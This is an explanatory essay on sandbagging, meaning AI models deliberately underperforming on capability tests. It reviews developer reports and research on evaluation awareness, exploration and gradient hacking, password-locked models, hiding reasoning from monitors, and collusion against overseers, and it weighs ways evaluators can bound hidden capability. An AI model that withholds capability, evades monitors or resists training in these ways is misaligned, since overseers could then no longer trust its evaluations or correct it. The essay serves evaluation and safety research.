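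A model also has more opportunity to hold back if it can detect that it is being tested. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2 during its alignment audit and found that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) reports these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The audit examined conduct, not skill, so the 43% isn't a rate of sandbagging. But the models that Jang and colleagues trained to underperform did so only when they detected a sign of an evaluation, and a capability test could contain such signs too.

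### What developers say could remain

Anthropic's risk reports treat sandbagging as a possible flaw in their own arguments. The February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 claims that the model has limited ability to reason out of sight or complete long software tasks, then includes a section on whether sandbagging could distort the picture. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, begins its case on misalignment by claiming that the company's models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities". It later lists the possibility that these capabilities are stronger than the company believes among the assessment's limitations. This admission is useful, but readers can't work out from "unlikely" how many points a test might have missed.

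Google DeepMind focuses on the skills a model would need to withhold capability unnoticed. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers four areas of severe risk and describes the company's approach to misalignment as exploratory. Version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026, adds a "tracked capability level" for stealth and situational awareness. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that such levels prompt assessment and mitigation before a risk becomes critical. If a model clearly lacked these skills, its low scores elsewhere would be easier to believe, but a stealthy model might also fail the stealth tests on purpose.

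In the gpt-oss model card, OpenAI describes the biology tests as measuring the model's "upper-bound capabilities", but it calls the hacking results lower bounds on what the model can do. It repeats this warning in the GPT-6 Astra card, adding that more skill might appear with further prompting, fine-tuning, longer attempts or different scaffolding.

A test that is too easy also can't give an upper bound. OpenAI has retired the hacking challenges it used for gpt-oss because newer models solve nearly all of them. It now places GPT-6 Astra at Critical, the level above High, in cybersecurity. In June 2026, METR (2026) gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Claude Mythos 5, hoping for a quick upper bound, but could not get one. It would have needed more hard tasks to find an upper bound by testing alone. METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects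 lasting several weeks, partly because the model's results fitted the trend of earlier models and partly because of information from Anthropic.

METR's September assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 likewise drew on a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher at the company, according to its published summary (METR, 2026). Such evidence depends on what the developer has noticed in its own use of the model and chooses to share, rather than on the model's effort in a test.

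## An argument that the ceiling has been reached, premise by premise

Reports on new models tend to conclude from a test score, without much explanation, that little capability remains hidden. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from Redwood Research, sets out what would have to be true for a score to be an upper bound on what a model does once it is in use. The argument has only a few premises, and the experiments described so far bear on all of them.

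### What users could extract and what the model might do unprompted

In the essay, a capability evaluation is a procedure that produces an upper bound on a model's score on a measure of risk in a particular deployment, such as the number of backdoors (deliberate hidden weaknesses) it inserts into a company's code each month. The evaluator builds a similar test task, elicits the best performance on it, and extrapolates from the result.

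Elicitation can serve two purposes. Human-bounding elicitation estimates how much a malicious user could get out of the model by prompting it, giving it tools or training it. Generalisation-bounding elicitation estimates how dangerous the model could become on its own if something in real use brings out behaviour that the test did not.

When the concern is malicious users, a red team stands in for them, so the evaluator has to ask whether the team is at least as capable. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors, who are probably more numerous and more skilled than the lone terrorists they represent. The contractors can't represent the whole machine-learning community, which will keep inventing better methods. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can repeat the tests as methods improve and tighten its safeguards if the results get worse. OpenAI no longer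 has that option for gpt-oss because it published the weights.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which sets out an argument that a model can't help with cyberattacks, notes that sandbagging matters less when the concern is people misusing the model. A model that withholds a skill from a competent red team will probably withhold it from an equally competent attacker. This reasoning doesn't apply when the concern is the model itself, because a model that withheld a skill in the test could later use it for its own ends. The rest of Redwood Research's argument is about that danger.

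### Two ways to defend a score

An evaluator can argue that the model probably isn't sandbagging, in which case good prompting may be enough. Alternatively, the evaluator can allow that it might be, and argue that training on the dangerous task would have put a stop to it. This second defence needs three premises to hold together:

- *Coverage.* A model that would hold back on the test tasks would also hold back on the training tasks.
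- *Punishment.* Holding back costs the model reward, or raises its loss in supervised fine-tuning.
- *Removal.* Where holding back is costly, training eliminates it.

To see how the parts combine, suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance the model is sandbagging. If it is, coverage holds with probability 0.8, punishment with probability 0.7 given coverage, and removal with probability 0.9 given both. Training then works in 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 50%, of the cases where the model is sandbagging, so the overall chance that the model is sandbagging and training fails to remove it is about 5%. But the last three probabilities must apply to models that sandbag, which may be the models best able to defeat the training. An evaluator who estimated these probabilities from ordinary models would probably understate the risk.

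Developers who prompt a helpful-only model and stop there are relying on the first defence. Redwood Research explains that training a model to comply removes underperformance that shows up across many tasks. A general reluctance to do harm would affect many training tasks, so the training would correct it. But sandbagging could be confined to a few strategically important tasks, including the capability test, and might never come up during training. The developer would still need a separate reason to think sandbagging is unlikely.

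### Is sandbagging unlikely?

Redwood Research suggests three kinds of evidence that a model isn't sandbagging. The model may be unable to work out how to sandbag, its scores may fit the trend of earlier models, and its pattern of successes and failures may look normal.

When the essay appeared, its author thought models were barely on the edge of such reasoning and could not sandbag selectively. *Safety case template for frontier AI* likewise called the models of its time "very unlikely to be capable" of it. These assessments no longer apply to the strongest models. Jang and colleagues found commercial models that reasoned about underperforming to influence their training, and GPT-6 Astra sandbagged on request while hiding its reasoning from a monitor. *Evaluation Awareness*, a review by the policy think tank IAPS, reports growing evidence that sandbagging already occurs. An evaluator of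 a frontier model must now argue that the model does not sandbag even though it can.

One way to do so is to watch the model's reasoning during the test. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) explains when this could work. If a model can scheme only openly in its written reasoning, a monitor can read its plans. If the model can disguise its plans there, trusting the monitor becomes much harder, and if it can plan without writing anything down, the paper considers the argument impossible with current methods. Astra has hidden its reasoning when told to, so the first case does not apply to it. OpenAI gives a similar caution about its alignment tests in Astra's system card, writing that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

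Reading a model's intentions can also suggest sandbagging that didn't happen. In *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026), models wrote that they meant to sandbag but then produced correct code. The paper suggests that the need to write working programs makes it harder to act on the intention. Jang and colleagues' models did underperform at programming, but only after being trained to.

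A model's answers may show that it is withholding capability even when its reasoning doesn't. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows a method that psychologists use to detect people who feign memory loss. Someone who guesses on 100 questions with four options each should get about 25 right, and has about a 1% chance of getting 15 or fewer. A score that low therefore suggests that the person knows the right answers and is avoiding them. The test would have caught the model in the activity-copying experiments that answered with a single letter and scored 4%. But the small models in *Below-Chance Blindness* that were told to underperform mostly favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers. If the right answers are evenly spread, a model that always picks the first option scores about 25%, the same as it would by guessing.

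Evaluators can also change a detail that should not affect performance and check whether performance changes. Redwood Research suggests describing the same research task as safety work in one version and as work on improving capabilities in another. *Propensities Please* makes a similar comparison, presenting data-analysis questions either alone or after a note saying that they test for the ability to sabotage research and that models scoring too high will undergo a procedure that weakens them. If a model did much worse after the note, its score without the note would be a lower bound on its ceiling. If the two scores matched, the model might be honest, or it might be holding back in both versions.

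None of this amounts to proof, so an evaluator with much at stake will also want the second defence.

### Ten dangerous tasks

The simplest argument for coverage is statistical. If the evaluator draws enough training and test tasks at random from the same source, any kind of task on which the model sandbags should appear in both sets.

Redwood Research shows how this can fail with an example in which a developer randomly splits ten dangerous tasks into five for training and five for testing. One of the test tasks is collusion, in which models secretly cooperate against their overseers, and the model does badly on it. This doesn't establish that the model can't collude. Collusion is an especially valuable skill to hide, so the model may have been sandbagging on that task alone, in which case there was no sandbagging on the five training tasks for training to correct.

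The chance of this happening depends on how many tasks the model holds back on. If it holds back on only one of the ten, that task has a 50% chance of landing in the test set. If it holds back on two, both land there in 56 of the 252 possible splits, or about 22% of the time. For three, the chance is about 8%. A model that sandbags widely is therefore easier to train against than one that hides a single skill.

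Swapping the halves and repeating the exercise doesn't solve the problem. Collusion is then among the training tasks, so the score may rise, but the evaluator can't easily tell whether training recovered the skill or taught it. A better plan is to write many different collusion tasks and put some in each half, but the same problem can return on a smaller scale if the model hides only one method of colluding. Redwood Research concludes that evaluators should ask directly whether the model might sandbag in training, instead of relying on the random split.

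Developers sometimes deliberately make the training tasks different from the test tasks, to avoid teaching the model the dangerous skill. For example, a model could evade safety tests by misbehaving only when "2024" appears in the prompt. Redwood Research thinks that even GPT-2, a very weak model by current standards, could learn this if trained to do it directly, so success after such training would be little evidence of what the model could do before. Reducing the overlap between training and test tasks makes it less likely that training teaches the skill, but it also makes it easier for the model to hold back only on the test tasks.

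Even a perfect random split can't make training and test conditions match for long answers, because in supervised fine-tuning the model predicts what follows text that someone else wrote, while in the test it continues its own. A model often computes, partway through its layers, which tokens it is likely to produce, so it can detect when the preceding text contains words it would probably not have produced. Developers may strengthen this ability when they train models to resist jailbreaks that insert words of agreement into the model's side of a conversation. A model could then imitate well on other people's text and withhold capability on its own.

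To prevent this, an evaluator could replace irregular stretches of the model's own answers with human writing, so that the model can't predict who wrote the next part. Reinforcement learning avoids the mismatch because the model trains on its own text, but the result then depends on the reward and on what the model explores.

### When the judge can't recognise excellent work

Rewards can't discourage underperformance that the judge fails to see. Suppose human judges score a model's research plans out of 10. They can tell a 4 from a 7 but not a 7 from a 9, so they give 7 to both. A model that could write plans worth 9 gets the same reward for writing plans worth 7. If every plan in a GRPO group is worth either 7 or 9, the rewards are all equal and training on that group changes nothing. The score climbs to 7 and levels off, and the evaluator has measured the highest quality the judges can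 recognize rather than the best the model can do.

The outcome is worse if the judges sometimes give an 8 to a polished plan with a hidden flaw. Training then favours that plan over the excellent one, and the model learns to exploit the judges' mistakes.

Redwood Research expects this to become a general problem only when models are highly superhuman, because a person can spend a week judging something that a model produced in five minutes. But models may surpass their judges at particular skills much earlier. The essay gives the example of a model that can tell from writing style who runs an anonymous Twitter account. The model could use that knowledge to convince a monitor that it isn't in a test, while a hurried human safety tester would probably never think of this method.

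Supervised fine-tuning also has a weakness, because the demonstrations may not show the model's own best method. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* adds that they can lead the model away from that method. For example, if a model solves hard physics problems best by writing simulations, fine-tuning it on exact mathematical solutions would make it less likely to try simulating. The paper also warns against taking demonstrations from a model that is sandbagging, since the training would then teach the weaker behaviour.

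The punishment premise is strongest where a program can check the result. If the task is to break into a computer, for example, the program only has to check whether the model got in, and nobody has to recognise a clever attack in advance. The premise is weakest for tasks such as planning research or persuading people, where much of the skill lies in choices that are hard to grade.

### Is it enough to be able to check?

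Joe Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, proposed a "no sandbagging on checkable tasks" hypothesis that if a model that isn't wildly superhuman can do a task, and people can check whether it has succeeded, they can nearly always get the model to do the task with existing training methods. In Carlsmith's example, nobody knows how to hack a certain computer, but people can check whether a model has hacked it because only a successful hack would make a blue banana appear on the screen. The hypothesis implies that developers could probably train a model capable of the hack to produce the banana, even if it would otherwise avoid doing so.

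A useful reading of "can do a task" is that the model would succeed if it were trying to. If the phrase instead meant that a little training would get the model to do the task, the hypothesis would be true by definition.

The main reason to believe the hypothesis is that the model already has the skill, so training only has to bring it out. The main reason to doubt it is exploration hacking. Carlsmith was unsure whether the hypothesis is true, and also considered a weaker version that covers only tasks people can do themselves and so can demonstrate.

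The two hypotheses are connected, because a model may not know which tasks people can demonstrate. If it holds back on a task they can demonstrate, they may train it on the solution and change its goals in the process. With 50 withheld skills, each with an independent 5% chance that the evaluators have a demonstration, the chance that they have at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. The model might decide that so much sandbagging isn't worth the risk. But then its own caution would have prevented the sandbagging, so an evaluator would need to know how it weighs the risks.

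Redwood Research considers a password that tells a monitoring model to ignore bad behaviour. The task is checkable, because people can see whether the monitor was fooled, but a model that knows the password can be confident that nobody else does and never use it. Carlsmith's hypothesis allows for "rare exceptions", and this would be one. Such exceptions do little harm to a developer who wants useful work from a model, since most tasks still get done, but an evaluator who wants to show that a dangerous skill is absent has to know in advance that the skill isn't one of the exceptions.

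### Does training remove what it punishes?

In 2023, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger gave an influential account of what an evaluator has to assume under each method of evaluation. An evaluator who only prompts the model has to assume that it isn't gaming the test. One who uses reinforcement learning has to assume that it isn't exploration hacking, and one who fine-tunes it on examples from the same source as the test has to assume that it isn't gradient hacking, which means behaving in a way that controls how training changes its own weights. In theory, a model could do this by committing itself to failing badly if its goals ever change, so that training finds no small improvement from changing them.

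Hubinger thought gradient hacking was so difficult that fine-tuning evaluations would probably remain trustworthy until models were well into the superhuman range, except in set-ups that made gradient hacking easy, such as letting a model edit its own weights or record its commitments in a database. Reinforcement learning ranked lower, but it can test skills that people can check but not demonstrate. The suggested compromise was to fine-tune the model on weak examples first, then use reinforcement learning to look for stronger ones. This works better if the model can't tell which problems people can solve.

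*Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* supports this confidence indirectly, with evidence from supervised fine-tuning. Researchers have tried to make safety training last by producing weights that resist further fine-tuning. One method, TAR, optimises the weights directly for this resistance, yet several hundred steps of fine-tuning consistently undo it. A model trying to protect itself would have a harder job, because it can influence only its own outputs and internal activity, while the researchers control the whole training process. The argument covers a model of roughly human ability, and later methods may resist fine-tuning better than TAR.

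Redwood Research worries more about ordinary failures. The essay does give a reason for optimism. A sandbagging model has to follow some line of thought such as "this is a test, so I should do badly", and dropping that thought is a simple change, so a few examples may be enough to train it away. But rare sandbagging may lower the model's score too little for training to correct it. If a model holds back on 2 tasks in 1,000, correcting this might improve the average score by only 0.2 points, which is hard to distinguish from noise. Yet either task could involve the capability that makes the model dangerous.

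Jang and colleagues' strongly trained programming models are already a counterexample to the removal premise for reinforcement learning, since coverage and punishment both held. Redwood Research proposes that overseers steer the search by suggesting a strategy, asking the model to try it, and checking that it did so competently. They could automate this by fine-tuning one model to suggest the strategies that people would think of after long reflection and another to verify the attempts. A person would write a replacement whenever an attempt looked suspiciously poor. This should catch a model that avoids obvious approaches, but it won't reveal a strategy that neither the people nor their models think of.

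*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), a later structured argument, has the same difficulty. It argues that two debating models will become honest if training brings them to a state where neither could do better by changing its strategy. To show that training has reached this state, a developer needs evidence that the models aren't passing up high rewards by leaving strategies untried. The paper calls such evidence an exploration guarantee and says that nobody yet knows how to get a robust one.

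One of its ideas is to freeze one debater and keep training the opponent. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, the opponent probably had no strong replies left to learn, which is some evidence against exploration hacking. The evidence is weaker if the opponent is a copy of the same model, since it might avoid the same replies for the same reasons.

### Could one lapse unravel the rest?

Ryan Greenblatt, who led the password-lock study, argues in Redwood Research's *Notes on countermeasures for exploration hacking* that reinforcement learning might not have to find every hidden skill separately. Suppose a model accidentally shows one skill it meant to hide. Training reinforces the successful attempt and may also weaken the general tendency to hold back. The model then tries other things it had been avoiding, training reinforces those, and the sandbagging breaks down. To keep sandbagging,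 the model would have to reveal some skills while still reliably hiding others, which could be a difficult policy to maintain.

Whether the process keeps going depends on how far each correction spreads. Suppose, as a simplification, that each reinforced lapse leads on average to m further lapses on other skills. If m is 0.5, the total is about 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 lapses, including the first. If m is 0.9, the total is 10. Above 1, the process can continue until the model has almost nothing left to hide, so a modest difference in how training generalises could determine whether one mistake reveals two skills or nearly all of them.

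Greenblatt's results suggest that unravelling isn't rapid. Reinforcement learning on the password-locked models took a reasonable number of attempts, but far more than a fast cascade would. If training on a few demonstrations of intermediate quality had weakened the models' general tendency to perform badly, it should have lifted them past the level of those demonstrations, but it didn't do so reliably. A model that held back deliberately might respond differently to training.

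The debate experiment is stronger evidence against the idea that training a model out of sandbagging on some subjects automatically stops it on the rest. In that experiment, progress on other subjects hardly spread to the health questions. In Redwood Research's terms, a model may decide both whether to sandbag in general and whether to sandbag on a particular kind of input. Evaluators hope that training changes the general decision, but it may change only the decision about a particular kind of input.

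Pooling attempts from several models could make lapses more common. The trainer lets different models attempt the same tasks and trains all of them on the best attempt. To keep a strategy hidden, every model would have to avoid it, and after each lapse they would have to settle on a new shared boundary without another lapse.

Pooling several models helps most when they don't know which strategy is best. A model facing ten plausible approaches could pick one and stick to it, so neither it nor the trainer learns how good the others are. If five models each picked an approach at random, the chance that at least one picked the best would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, compared with 10% for a single model. Pooling helps much less when every model knows what to hide. For example, five models that know about the same flaw in Linux can all keep quiet about it without coordinating.

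If one model in a capability test finds a strategy and the trainer teaches it to the others, their later scores no longer measure what they could do before they were taught. The evaluator should record which model succeeded first and treat the others' gains as possibly taught.

### Calculating a safety margin

Redwood Research accepts in its essay that some underperformance may remain after elicitation, as long as a safety margin allows for it. The essay doesn't give a size for the margin, but one way to calculate it is to test elicitation on models with known ceilings.

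Suppose an evaluator has 19 test models that hold back and whose ceilings are known. The evaluator applies the same elicitation to each and records the remaining gap between its score and its ceiling. Most gaps are 2 or 3 points, and the largest is 9. A new model scores 41% after the same elicitation. Adding the largest gap gives an estimated upper bound of 50% for its ceiling.

If the new model comes from the same population as the other 19, its gap is equally likely to have any rank by size among the 20. The chance that it is the largest is therefore 1 in 20, or less if ties are possible, so the margin is too small at most 5% of the time. This holds whatever the shape of the distribution. Statisticians use the same reasoning in conformal prediction, a method for putting reliable ranges around predictions, and *Design-based conformal prediction* (2023) calls it an exact result for finite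 samples.

A 95% bound of this kind needs at least 19 test models. With n models, the chance that the next gap exceeds all the earlier ones can be as high as 1/(n + 1), which is 1 in 6 for five models, 1 in 20 for 19, and 1 in 100 for 99. With fewer than 19, the general theorem in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives a 95% range that includes every possible value.

The 5% is an average over repetitions of the whole procedure, including the choice of the 19 test models. For a particular set of 19, the real risk may be higher or lower. An unlucky set might contain only models that were easy to elicit. For gaps that vary continuously, the chance that the real risk exceeds 10% is 0.9¹⁹, or about 14%. To be 95% confident that the real risk is no more than 5%, the evaluator would need 59 test models, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05.

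The argument depends on the new model coming from "the same population" as the 19 test models, which means that nothing except chance makes its gap likely to be larger than theirs. That is a strong assumption if researchers built the test models with password locks and the new one learned to sandbag during its ordinary training. The assumption also fails if the evaluator refined the elicitation method on the same 19 models, because their gaps would then be unusually small. The evaluator should develop the method on one set of models and measure the gaps on another.

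*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) proves that, for a weighted version of the method, mild violations of the assumption lead only to mild errors in coverage. But the evaluator may not know whether the violation is mild. If there is a 10% chance that the new model belongs to a different population about which nothing is known, the bound on the risk rises from 5% to 0.9 × 5% + 10%, or 14.5%. Adding more password-locked models would reduce the first term but not the 10%.

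### Three limits of tests on artificial models

Redwood Research gives three reasons why success on test models may not carry over to a model that sandbags by itself.

Researchers designed every test model to underperform, and this artificial sandbagging may work differently from the natural kind. *An empirical study of methods for SFTing opaque reasoning* shows how the difference can make a training method look more successful than it is. Its test models held back because their system prompts told them to, and some training methods restored their performance. Those methods worked by damaging the models' ability to follow a system prompt. They did not make the models averse to sandbagging, so they would not have worked on a model that held back for its own reasons. The team wanted to repeat the experiment with models trained to sandbag, but had trouble making any whose sandbagging withstood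 even weak countermeasures.

Redwood Research thinks testing a few very different kinds of model would do much to answer this objection. If the theory is right that training easily removes a model's decision to underperform, the cause of that decision shouldn't matter much. Success on a handful of models that hold back for unrelated reasons would therefore support the theory far more than success on nineteen versions of one password lock.

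A model may also sandbag the test of the elicitation method. To find out whether gradient hacking could defeat fine-tuning, an evaluator needs a model to attempt gradient hacking as well as it can. A model hiding this ability would fail on purpose, and the evaluator would need another elicitation method to detect this. The evaluator can limit the regress by testing simpler skills that gradient hacking probably requires, such as predicting how training on one example will change the model's internals. The evaluator can compute the correct answers for these tests, and so can fine-tune the model on them. The conclusion still depends on those skills being easier than gradient hacking.

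Finally, researchers can't observe the ceiling of a skill they have never seen, so they can't measure how far a model falls short of it. Redwood Research describes a possible future model that learns from experience by updating an internal memory. Its developers train it on tasks lasting days, but it can also learn over a month. They can't train this longer-term ability directly, because the methods for training such memories work poorly over very long periods. If the model hides the ability, they can't build a test model that hides the same one, because they have never seen it.
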